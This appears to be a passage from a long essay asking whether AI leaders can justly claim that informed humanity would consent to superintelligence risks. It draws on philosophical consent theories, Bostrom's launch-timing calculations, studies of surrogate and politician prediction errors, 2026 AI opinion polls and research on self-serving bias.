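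p < g/(r + g).

Suppose g is 20 years and p is 40%. A retired teacher has 8 years left, a farmer has 25, and the teacher's eighteen-year-old granddaughter has 70.

| | Years left now | Highest acceptable p | Expected years if p = 40% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 8 | 71% | 16.8 | +8.8 |
| Farmer | 25 | 44% | 27 | +2 |
| Granddaughter | 70 | 22% | 54 | −16 |

If they care only about their own expected years, the teacher and the farmer should want the gamble and the granddaughter should not. All three know the same facts, and none of them has made a mistake. They differ because, at these odds, the gamble adds expected years for anyone with fewer than 30 left and reduces them for anyone with more.

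### How many have to agree

These three people would vote two to one to take the gamble, even though together they would lose a net 5.2 expected years, because the granddaughter loses more than the other two gain. If everyone had to agree, they would refuse.

Unanimity is the standard closest to medicine, where no patient's agreement can stand in for another's. Häggström considers extending it to large engineering projects and finds a dilemma, following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Giving each person a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects a great many people, but anything less, in Hansson's view, is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that the medical idea does not suit decisions on this scale, but he still thinks that AI companies need collective consent through democratic institutions. That would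 take elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters who understand it, and he wrote in August 2025 that the world had neither.

A veto also favours whatever happens when nobody agrees. The granddaughter can block the gamble, but if refusing it also needed unanimous consent, her grandfather could block the refusal, because he would lose nearly nine years. So somebody has to decide what counts as doing nothing. The Oversight Committee could say that Agent-4 is already running, so stopping it is the change that needs consent. That seems backwards when running it endangers people, but a unanimity rule doesn't settle which option counts as doing nothing.

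The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a standard between majority rule and a veto for each person in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Roughly, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would allow it. One person's objection can defeat a majority, but only if it is reasonable, which depends partly on what others would suffer if she got her way. Scanlon compares people's objections one by one and doesn't add up many small ones to outweigh a large one.

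Under Scanlon's test, the granddaughter might have the stronger objection, because she would lose 16 expected years with the gamble, while her grandfather would lose 8.8 without it. His objection might be stronger if the worse off get priority, because he has only 8 years without the gamble and she would still expect 54 with it. Philosophers who use this approach also disagree about whether to measure an objection by the chance of a loss or by the loss itself, which for her could be all 70 years. The test is a good guide to which considerations to compare, but the committee can't use it to work out what is right from what people would agree to, because the committee must first judge which refusals are reasonable.

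### Bostrom on risk and long lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a defender much better material than a twenty-year gain. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and points out that 170,000 people already die every day. Let m₀ be a person's yearly risk of death now and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ stand for the quality of life before and after. By Bostrom's calculation, launching at once raises people's quality-adjusted life expectancy if

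p < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

With a constant yearly risk of death m, life expectancy is 1/m. If life expectancy rises from r to r + g and quality stays the same, m₁/m₀ is r/(r + g), so the limit is again g/(r + g). Bostrom puts the world's average remaining life expectancy at 40 years. The limit is then one third for a gain of 20 years, or two thirds if life would also be twice as good. In his main case, he assumes that superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old. People could then expect to live about 1,400 years, and the limit would be 97%.

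Benefits on that scale nearly remove the disagreement between the teacher and his granddaughter. His limit would be above 99% and hers 95%, so at p = 40% they and the farmer should all accept. This supports the trustee claim, because self-interested people of very different ages could all have reason to accept the same large risk. The argument depends on whether superintelligence would deliver such lives, and on whether people value their thousandth year as much as their next one.

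Bostrom doubts that people value all years of life equally. He writes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them, and that they might refuse even with $10,000 added. By the simple formula, the toss is exactly even because g equals r and the limit is 50%, so any bonus should make it attractive. When he gives later years less value, the best launch date is generally further off.

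His models also allow for delay, and in many of them it is best to reach the necessary capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment while researchers make the system safer. When tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, he recommends deciding whether to launch or wait based on the results, not on a date fixed in advance. Even old people may gain from a delay. The teacher's yearly risk of death is about one in eight, so he has roughly an 88% chance of surviving another year. If a year's work cut the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 20%, his chance of reaching the long life would rise from 60% to about 70% (0.88 × 0.8). The teacher would therefore want to wait, although by the simple formula he would accept a risk far above 40% if the choice were now or never.

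### Families and people not yet born

Real people also care about each other. Bostrom notes that an old man might prefer a later launch for his grandchildren's sake and a young woman an earlier one for her parents' sake, and he suspects that these preferences roughly cancel out. The teacher and his granddaughter show how this could happen. At p = 40%, she loses 16 expected years and he gains 8.8, so he should refuse the gamble if he gives her years more than 55% of the weight he gives his own. At p = 30%, their combined expected years rise from 78 to 82.6, so if she cared about him as much as herself, she should accept a gamble she would refuse on her own account. If each cared about the other this much, they would agree to refuse at 40% and accept at 30%.

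Other wishes don't cancel in this way. An online commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that ordinary people also want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the paper, and he stresses in the preface that anyone who wants to know which timeline is best overall would have to consider other important factors.

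Counting future people can greatly lower the limit. Let R be the total years that living people have left, G the total years they would gain, and F the years that people not yet born would live if humanity survived. Suppose that extinction eliminates F and success leaves it unchanged. The limit is then G/(R + G + F). For eight billion people with 40 years left and 20 to gain, R is 320 billion and G is 160 billion. Häggström quotes an older estimate by Bostrom of 10¹⁶ potential future humans on this planet, and calls it conservative. If each lives for 70 years, the limit falls to about one in four million.

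Some arguments support a higher number. Advanced AI might protect humanity from other dangers, which is Aaronson's reason for tolerating 2%, and philosophers disagree about whether people who never exist lose anything. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept higher risks.

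These calculations give limits from one in four million to 97%. Part of that range reflects uncertainty about what AI could do for people, which research might reduce. Much of the rest depends on whether the people in the imagined agreement count future generations and how much they care about very long lives. Anyone who says what informed humanity would accept has assumed answers to both of these questions, perhaps without noticing.

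In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that most people think about their lives in Bostrom's way. He expects that the average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a thousand-year life, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95% or even 1%. He considers it a kind of paternalism to reply that people are confused and that their true preferences are closer to Bostrom's, and he will not accept it when it means a 95% chance that everyone dies.

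Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, which he thinks suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". This is partly unfair, since Bostrom is calculating what would be good for people and says that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. But the complaint would apply fully to an executive who cited Bostrom's paper as proof that people would agree. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He admits that requiring everybody's consent would amount to a ban, which "even I might say is a bit much".

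### The veil of ignorance

If informed people disagree because their circumstances differ, one remedy is to take away some of their knowledge. Rawls does this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) with a "veil of ignorance". The people behind it know general facts about human life but not their own wealth, talents, religion or generation, so they can't favour the old or the young out of self-interest.

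Everyone behind the veil is in the same situation, so they should all reach the same conclusion, but the veil does not determine which one. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that each person should reason as though she had an equal chance of being anyone. The three people in the example would average 34.3 years without the gamble and 32.6 with it, so they would all refuse. If p were 30%, they would average 38 years with the gamble and would all accept.

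Rawls, unlike Harsanyi, thought that people behind the veil would have no basis for assigning such probabilities and would choose the principles whose worst outcome was least bad. Under this rule, they would reject the gamble even at p = one in a million, because immediate death is worse than anything refusal would bring. The rule is far too cautious for general use, since nobody who followed it could cross a street, but Rawls meant it for the basic institutions of a society, not for every risky choice. Still, the two versions of the veil can give opposite answers about Agent-4, so the committee would have to argue for one version.

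The veil helps counter a bias the committee may not notice. Ten Americans, most of them probably well off and middle-aged, might ask what they would think if they could turn out to be a child in Lima. But the veil also hides people's religions and other deep commitments, which Enoch thinks give some refusals their weight. An agreement reached without those commitments may be fair, but it is less clear that it can be attributed to the people who hold them.

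### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) instead imagines people with more knowledge. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out what humanity would want under improved conditions. This is probably the most ambitious version of the idea that a few people could build something for everyone and have it serve what everyone would want.

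Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew. Yudkowsky calls this his volition, as distinct from his decision. For humanity as a whole he imagines four changes:

- People know more, as Fred would if someone opened the boxes.
- They think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better.
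- They are more like the people they wish they were, so that a man who hates his neighbour but wishes he didn't would lose some of the hatred.
- They have "grown up farther together", learning from one another as they would in real life.

The further these changes go, the greater the "distance", as Yudkowsky calls it, from the actual person. At a short distance, Fred would agree as soon as someone explained. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the answer became obvious to him. At a long distance, his present self could not understand it at all. The word "informed" usually suggests a short distance. A committee member who says that people would accept Agent-4 after several years of studying AI is relying on a medium distance, but may still talk as though he were only showing them what is in a box.

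"Coherent" means that people's extrapolated wishes must converge. Yudkowsky thought a strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%, so this is not a majority vote. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and to "be conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Later in the essay he downgraded these rules to something humanity might choose for itself at a later stage, but he kept the requirement that the AI must not force an answer. If people's wishes remain too chaotic, it should stop and leave the matter open, because humanity may have no coherent wish.

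Yudkowsky hoped for more agreement than this suggests. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, and he thought that goodwill adds up across people while hatreds tend to cancel out. The gamble is a harder case because the teacher and his granddaughter have no mistake to correct. They might still converge if each became kinder and came to care fully about the other. But anyone who predicts this on their behalf is predicting their moral growth as well as their knowledge, and can easily assume that their kindness would resemble his own.

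Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers of such an AI "are ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. His main reason is that they may be badly wrong about morality without knowing it. He guessed that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights for the AI to protect, he would get at least three wrong, and later generations would have to live with his errors.

Yudkowsky tests this with a thought experiment in which the programmers belong to al-Qaeda and are careful, sincere and afraid of making a terrible mistake. Telling them to adopt our values would be useless. The best general advice we could give them is to distrust their present opinions and consult all of humanity, and they would have reason to give us the same advice. Yudkowsky adds that if builders could write their own values into the machine, everyone else would have a motive to fight over who builds it. In a later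 post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he repeats that builders should not directly impress their personal values on the AI, and recalls how painful it was when people who thought they knew better acted on his behalf.

He admits that programmers would keep considerable influence, because they would choose how to define people's wishes, and different definitions might lead to different futures. So he would let them switch the system off but not steer it, and would allow them about three attempts at a definition, so that they couldn't keep trying until they liked the result. He also accepts that a large majority might want to disenfranchise a minority. He refuses to have the programmers rule this out, since that would put them back in charge. Many people will see that risk as a strong reason to want some fixed rights, no matter who has to write them.

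Yudkowsky explicitly rejects the defence an AI executive might offer, that she is trying to do by hand what he wanted a machine to do. He thinks a person should help others only in ways a friend would readily agree to, because people predict each other too unreliably and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over his protests. By that standard, the Oversight Committee would have to tell the European leaders what it knows and change their minds before it could claim to follow their volition. It also could not appeal to what humanity would want after long reflection, because nobody has found out what that is.

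### The argument from refusal

Critics of the companies use hypothetical consent too. Lovely writes that no one voted for the project of building AI to replace human beings, "nor would they if given the chance". He asks Amodei whether any country's public would choose to build a technology designed to replace its labour. He also asks whether a citizens' assembly or a Brexit-scale referendum would permit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

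Lovely and a defender of the trustee claim both imagine what people would choose, and they reach opposite answers. They could both be right, because Lovely is mostly asking about voters as they are, or after an assembly has given them time to learn, while the defender is asking about people who know what the leaders know. They also describe the choice differently. People would probably vote differently on "a machine to replace your labour" and "a cure for your mother's cancer", though the two may be the same technology.

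So Lovely should give his readers the same details as the defender. Two of the three people in the example would take a 40% risk of death for 20 more years if they thought only of themselves, and Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. Someone who confidently says that all these people would refuse is speaking for them without asking, as is an executive who says they would accept.

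Even so, Lovely's argument depends much less on his prediction than the defender's does on hers. Nobody voted for this, and that complaint stands even if people would have voted yes. The defender substitutes imagined agreement for a vote, so her argument fails if that agreement is doubtful. Her prediction is also more dangerous to get wrong. If leaders go ahead because they wrongly expect people to accept, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake, whereas if they wait because they wrongly expect people to refuse, the mistake can still be corrected, though some people will die who might have lived, which is a grave loss.

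Several recent proposals call for people's actual agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a public statement from late 2025 that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, counts more than 133,000 signatures on the statement and reports that prominent researchers consider it impermissible to develop superintelligence without "explicit humanity-wide consent". The word "explicit" excludes hypothetical consent, but "humanity-wide" could mean everyone or most people in every country. Rost does not say which, because he is mainly asking whether a superintelligent AI could ever govern people legitimately.

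If humanity-wide consent means everyone's consent, requiring it amounts to a ban. If it means the consent of Häggström's solid majority, and that majority is two thirds, the majority could still expose more than 2.6 billion people to a risk of death against their will, although those people would have had a vote.

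## How well people predict what others would accept

A leader who can't hold a worldwide vote on AI may still believe she knows how it would turn out. Suppose she is honest and has nothing to gain either way (a stake would make the task harder). Nobody can directly test her ability to predict the result, because nobody knows what informed humanity would say. But researchers have tested people on easier versions of her task, where they could compare the prediction with the real answer.

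### Relatives at the bedside

When a patient can't speak for herself, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, either someone she named in advance or her next of kin. The surrogate's job is to make the choice the patient would have made. Hospitals therefore use hypothetical consent every day, and researchers can check how accurately surrogates predict patients' choices by questioning patients who are still able to answer.

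Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes the method. Patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, such as a stroke that left them in a coma and on a breathing machine. Each surrogate separately predicted the patient's answers. Over 90% of the situations involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

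Surrogates correctly predicted patients' wishes on matters of life and death 68% of the time. Guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions right. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and neither did those who had already discussed the patient's wishes.

Later research gives similar figures. In *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies about patients who lose their mental capacities, the median rate of agreement between surrogates and patients is 71%, with results from 33% to 100%. A 1994 study in that review found that surrogates who had talked with the patient were more accurate, so discussion may sometimes help. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites earlier evidence that such talks mainly make people less likely to admit that they don't know. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's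 decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of African-American dialysis patients and their surrogates in which only 35% of pairs agreed on the goals of care, and the surrogates' confidence had little to do with whether they agreed.

A high score can also be misleading. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* gave 200 pairs four choices about treating a stroke. In one, the patient could take a clot-dissolving drug or go untreated, and surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, and surrogates predicted a yes equally often, so the two would have agreed about 95.1% of the time by chance (0.975² + 0.025²). The study uses a statistic called kappa to correct for this:

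kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is chance. A stranger who answered yes for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time, more often than the relatives were.

Another choice was whether to join an adaptive trial, an experiment in which researchers adjust the treatment plan as results come in. About 58% of patients were willing to join. Surrogates predicted patients' answers correctly in about 49% of cases, and kappa was slightly below zero. So surrogates looked accurate when nearly all patients wanted the same thing, but did no better than chance when patients disagreed about something new and uncertain, which is much closer to the situation with advanced AI.

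Some researchers want to supplement relatives' judgments with patient preference predictors, algorithms that estimate what a particular patient would choose. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom liked the idea. But the surrogates wanted to control how the predictions were used, and some feared that the predictors would be biased against minorities or that hospitals would use them to refuse expensive care. The other five would not use a predictor because they based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen.

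Surrogates apparently often focus more on a patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites another study in which 78% of them did so. An AI executive could easily do the same, starting with the question of what people would accept and switching to what would be good for them without noticing.

The executive's task is in most respects harder than the surrogate's. A husband deciding for his wife has known her for decades, while the executive has never met most of the people her decision affects. However, she only has to predict what share of them would accept it, and mistakes about individuals can cancel out. Suppose 60% of people would accept a decision and she guesses each person's answer with 68% accuracy, whether it is yes or no. Her guesses would put acceptance at 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.32, or about 54%, so she would correctly predict that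 a majority would accept even though she was wrong about billions of people.

### Politicians' estimates of public opinion

A trustee can rely on her predictions of what others would accept only if her mistakes don't lean too far in one direction. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, found that politicians' mistakes do lean too far in one direction. In their main survey, in 2014, 1,803 American state legislators and candidates estimated what percentage of people in their districts would agree with various policies. Broockman and Skovron compared these estimates with a national survey of 56,200 people.

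Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their districts were. On average, they put support for same-sex marriage at 50%, when it was 57%. Their largest error was on background checks for all gun sales, which they thought 48% of their constituents supported, when 84% did.

Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians misjudge public opinion partly because of who contacts them. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of Congress's office. If thousands of politicians hear too much from the same sort of person, combining their guesses won't remove the error. The people an AI executive hears from are probably even less typical of humanity.

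Politicians elsewhere also misjudge public opinion. Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccurate Politicians*, interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. All but the Swiss estimated national or regional opinion on about eight prominent policies. They put the majority on the wrong side 29% of the time, and 70% of those mistakes concerned policies on which at least 60% of citizens took the same side. About one politician in five did no better than chance.

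Walgrave and colleagues gave ordinary citizens the same task as politicians. The politicians' estimates were off by 17.6 percentage points on average and the citizens' by 20.9, while random guesses would have been off by about 30. Despite years of campaigning, the politicians were about three points more accurate than the citizens.

A defender of the trustee claim might cite these studies as partial support. Politicians did clearly better than chance, and Broockman and Skovron found that their estimates closely followed real differences between districts, though they were too conservative nearly everywhere. A leader could also commission a poll. But elected politicians have strong reasons to learn what voters think, and those in the studies were estimating existing opinions on familiar subjects in their own country. An AI executive needs to know what people in two hundred countries would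 think if they learned things they do not yet know.

### Taking oneself as typical

People who don't know what others think often start from what they think themselves, which can lead them to overestimate how many others share their choices. Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House named this the false-consensus effect in 1977. In one of their experiments, they asked students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large sign, such as one that read "Eat at Joe's". Students who agreed thought about six in ten others would agree too, while those who refused thought only about a third would. In 1985, Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled 115 tests of the effect and found it robust.

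The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that this can be perfectly sensible. Suppose a student has no idea how many others would wear the sign and treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If she then learns that k out of n people said yes, her best estimate of the share is

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

When her own answer is the only one she has, this is 2/3 if she said yes and 1/3 if she said no, which is very close to what the students guessed. So one's own reaction is evidence about other people, and a leader can reasonably consult it.

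People give their own opinion too much weight when they have other evidence about what others think. If a poll of 2,000 people finds that 31% would continue with AI development, a leader who would also continue should raise her estimate by only about 0.03 of a percentage point. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement found in 1994 that this bias persisted even after they had explained it to participants.

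People with power also overestimate how much others agree with them. The University of Antwerp's *How accurate are politicians' estimations of public opinion?* reports that politicians often wrongly assume that voters share their views, especially voters who support their party. In a Niskanen Center podcast interview, *elites misperceive the public*, a researcher whose work goes beyond politicians describes a persistent and fairly large effect in which "elites believe the public believes what they do". He and his colleagues found that the effect was no stronger among people with more partisan sources of information.

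In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee splits 6–4 over Agent-4. If its members followed this pattern, the six would tend to think that informed people would accept the risk, and the four would tend to think that they would refuse it, although all ten had seen the same evidence. At least four members would be wrong about what informed people would accept, though all ten could be sincere.

### What people say about AI in 2026

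Leaders can consult the many polls about AI instead of relying on introspection. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national US polls from that year.

| Poll | Sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly |
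| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Should US companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% move faster |
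| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |

Every poll found a majority worried about the pace of AI, but the share who want to stop it probably depends a good deal on the wording. Quinnipiac and CBS News polled people about a week apart, and 30% chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll, compared with 12% in CBS's. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and offered a stop only until someone could evaluate their safety, which sounds more reasonable than stopping for good. Anyone who claims that the public does or doesn't want to stop AI should specify which poll question they are relying on.

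Opinion in other rich countries is similar. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* ("AI panic is spreading globally") reports a six-country poll that Public First conducted for Politico in September 2026. Respondents could choose to pause AI, on the ground that it is already good enough and a pause would reduce the risks, or to continue for the sake of significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, with Canada, France, Spain and the United States in between. Between 30% and 40% in each country wanted to continue. More than half in every country saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity.

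These six countries have about 8% of the world's population. The figures don't show what people think in Lagos or Lima, where the hope of better medicine and the fear of foreign control could both be stronger.

Fewer polls directly address superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, sponsored a survey of 2,000 US adults that it published in October 2025. About 5% favoured fast development without regulation, while 64% wanted superhuman AI developed only once it is proven safe and controllable, or never. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports a 2023 poll of 1,118 Americans in which 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that is also worried about AI, sponsored that poll. Sponsors choose the questions, so these results deserve some caution, though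 polls by news organisations have found similar attitudes.

Poll results on who should make decisions about AI are less favorable to the companies. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia, including 61% of Republicans, wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that the public wants companies and government to share responsibility and tends not to think that companies will manage AI responsibly by themselves.

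*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll of 1,502 registered voters, who thought the American public should decide the future of AI, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires. Few people would choose the billionaires in a question worded that way. The poll's sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had worked to defeat.

None of these answers settles what informed people would accept. They are more direct evidence about the other reading of premise 4, that people would accept these leaders as the ones to decide. People can judge whom they trust without understanding neural networks, and most Americans don't trust these leaders.

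### The reply that the public is uninformed

In November 2026, Anderson Cooper of CBS asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one, no one, honestly no one," Amodei answered, and said he was deeply uncomfortable that a few people were making these decisions. *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026), a conservative opinion piece in Townhall, argued that he needn't be. It claimed that fearful voters would block almost any advance, that most people can't imagine much beyond what already exists, and that the market is already a democratic check because companies learn from it what people want.

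The point about the market is weaker than it looks. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which 50% of Americans said AI was good for them personally, but 57% said it was bad for society. Some people who find a product useful evidently wish the industry behind it were different, and their purchases can't show this.

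The point about ignorance is stronger. AI came last among 13 issues that voters in Gold's poll said they cared about, so many of them have probably not thought about it much. CBS News found that most Americans wanted AI development to slow down or stop, and that most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both could happen if China slowed down too, but asking for a quick opinion on each doesn't show which wish people would give up if they had to choose.

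Current opinion is poor evidence of informed opinion, but it is still some evidence, and a leader who sets it aside needs better evidence. Her own judgment of what people would say if they understood the issue is a prediction of the kind that relatives and politicians often get wrong. She also cannot infer from people's ignorance which way their views would move, since learning more about AI can make someone either more or less willing to accept the risk.

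She should also be able to say what evidence would count against her claim. If she treats everyone who refuses as uninformed because they refuse, no evidence could show that she was wrong. A testable claim would imply, for example, that people who know more about AI are closer to her view than people who know less, that this difference remains among those with no job or money in the industry, and that people move towards her view when they hear the best arguments on both sides. She would have to state these predictions before she saw the answers.

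There is some evidence on the first of these predictions. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center compared 5,410 US adults with 1,013 experts, people whose work or research relates to AI. It found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. We would expect this difference if knowledge made people more favourable to AI.

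But people who already like AI are also more likely to make a career of it, and their careers then depend on it, so the gap may have little to do with what they know. Among the experts, 63% of the men expected a positive effect, compared with 36% of the women. The men and women may work in different parts of the field or have different things to fear from AI, but it would be strange to attribute so large a difference to the women being uninformed.

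The gap between experts and the public nearly disappears on regulation. Pew asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, and 58% of the public and 56% of the experts chose not far enough. The experts were far more hopeful about the technology but no more willing to leave the companies alone, which makes it harder to assume that informed people would come round to letting the companies decide.

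The 2023 Vox poll tested a common industry argument, that it is better for America to build superintelligence than for China to. Most respondents rejected it in each of five wordings. One sentence in a survey is much less than a real education, and the CBS News results suggest that competition with China may matter more to people now, but these respondents had heard the argument that was supposed to change their minds.

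Whether information would change people's answers depends partly on why they gave them. Suppose two people both say that development should stop. One believes that the risk of disaster is 20% and would accept up to 10%, so she would change her mind if she learned that the risk was 5%. The other already believes that it is 5% but would accept only 1%, so the same information would not change his answer. They disagree with the executive for different reasons, but a poll that asks only whether development should stop would not distinguish between them.

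People's estimates of AI risk may only partly explain whether they want a pause. In the Politico poll of 2,064 Americans, as reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted a pause. At least 15% therefore saw such a risk but didn't choose a pause, though some of them may have been undecided. They might value AI's benefits more than others do, or doubt that a pause would work.

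Polls differ on which generation is more cautious about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. But in a 2025 poll described in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 91% of baby boomers and only 74% of Generation Z preferred companies to go slowly and get AI right. If people reason like the retired teacher and his granddaughter, a leader would expect the young to be more cautious because they have more years to lose. That prediction would have been right in the first poll and wrong in the second.

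Deliberative exercises, which give a representative group of people balanced information and time to discuss it, can test how far their answers change.

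## How self-interest distorts the judgment of what others would accept

Even a leader with nothing to gain can misjudge what people would accept, and the people who make decisions about advanced AI usually have a good deal to gain. If the technology works, executives may become very rich and officials may win elections. They have a conflict of interest, meaning a personal stake that could distort a judgment they owe to others.

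### Cheating and honest error

Suppose the maker of the new boiler paid the heating engineer a commission. She may have cheated her neighbours by replacing the old boiler for the money, knowing that a cheap repair would keep it safe for years. But the commission may instead have swayed her judgment, so that she saw a rusty valve another engineer would have repaired and sincerely believed the boiler was about to fail. She would then pass a lie-detector test, because she wanted what was best for the building and believed her neighbours would agree, but they would still have paid for a boiler they didn't need.

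The charge of cheating is an objection to premise 3 of the trustee claim, that the decision-makers aim at humanity's good. It is hard to prove and probably unfair to many people at AI companies. The charge of honest error is compatible with premise 3, but it gives us a reason to distrust the leaders' belief in premise 4, that informed people would agree. It also calls for different remedies, because fear of exposure may stop a cheat but has no effect on someone who doesn't know she is favouring herself.

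### One lawsuit, read from two sides

People make honest errors of this kind with very little at stake. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, asked pairs of students to settle a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a car driver. Autor (2006) describes the procedure in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had the same file. They guessed how much a Texas judge had awarded after reading it ($30,560) and said what a neutral person would think fair. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a dollar. They then had half an hour to settle, while imaginary legal fees mounted every five minutes.

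The researchers varied only when students learned which side they were on. Some learned it before they opened the file, and others after they had read it and written down their guesses. In a survey of such experiments, McAdams (1998) reports that 94% of pairs settled when they learned their sides last, but only 72% when they learned them first. The two sides' guesses differed only among students who knew their side while they read. In an earlier version, from 1993, plaintiffs expected the judge to award $14,527 more than defendants did, a gap nearly half as large as the award.

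These students had no reason to lie, because an accurate guess earned them more than a self-serving one, and in the 1993 version the researchers promised not to show the guesses to the other side. The roles were also assigned at random, so the gap can't have come from differences between people who sue and people who don't. People who already have a side seem to weigh the same facts differently without noticing. An AI leader who predicts what informed people would say has a similar task, since she is also guessing how others would judge the facts when she has a side herself.

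The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who learned their role first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. One of the statistical analyses favoured the hypothesis of no effect, which the researchers attributed to the small size of the difference. They still judged the replication a success, and found that how participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect on settlement.

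Judgment can be biased even when no money is at stake. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, describe an experiment by Eigen and Listokin in which first-year law students argued a closely balanced case in a mock court. The students were assigned their clients at random, yet on average they came to believe that the law favoured their own side. Paying people to be accurate doesn't reliably reduce this bias. In a study by Engel and Glöckner, which Stark and Milyavsky also cite, a reward of 100 euros for predicting a court's ruling did not reduce it.

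Self-interest also shifts people's ideas of fairness. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a study by Messick and Sentis in which one person had worked seven hours for $25, and participants said what another should get for working ten. On average, they thought $35.24 was fair when they had worked the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 when somebody else had.

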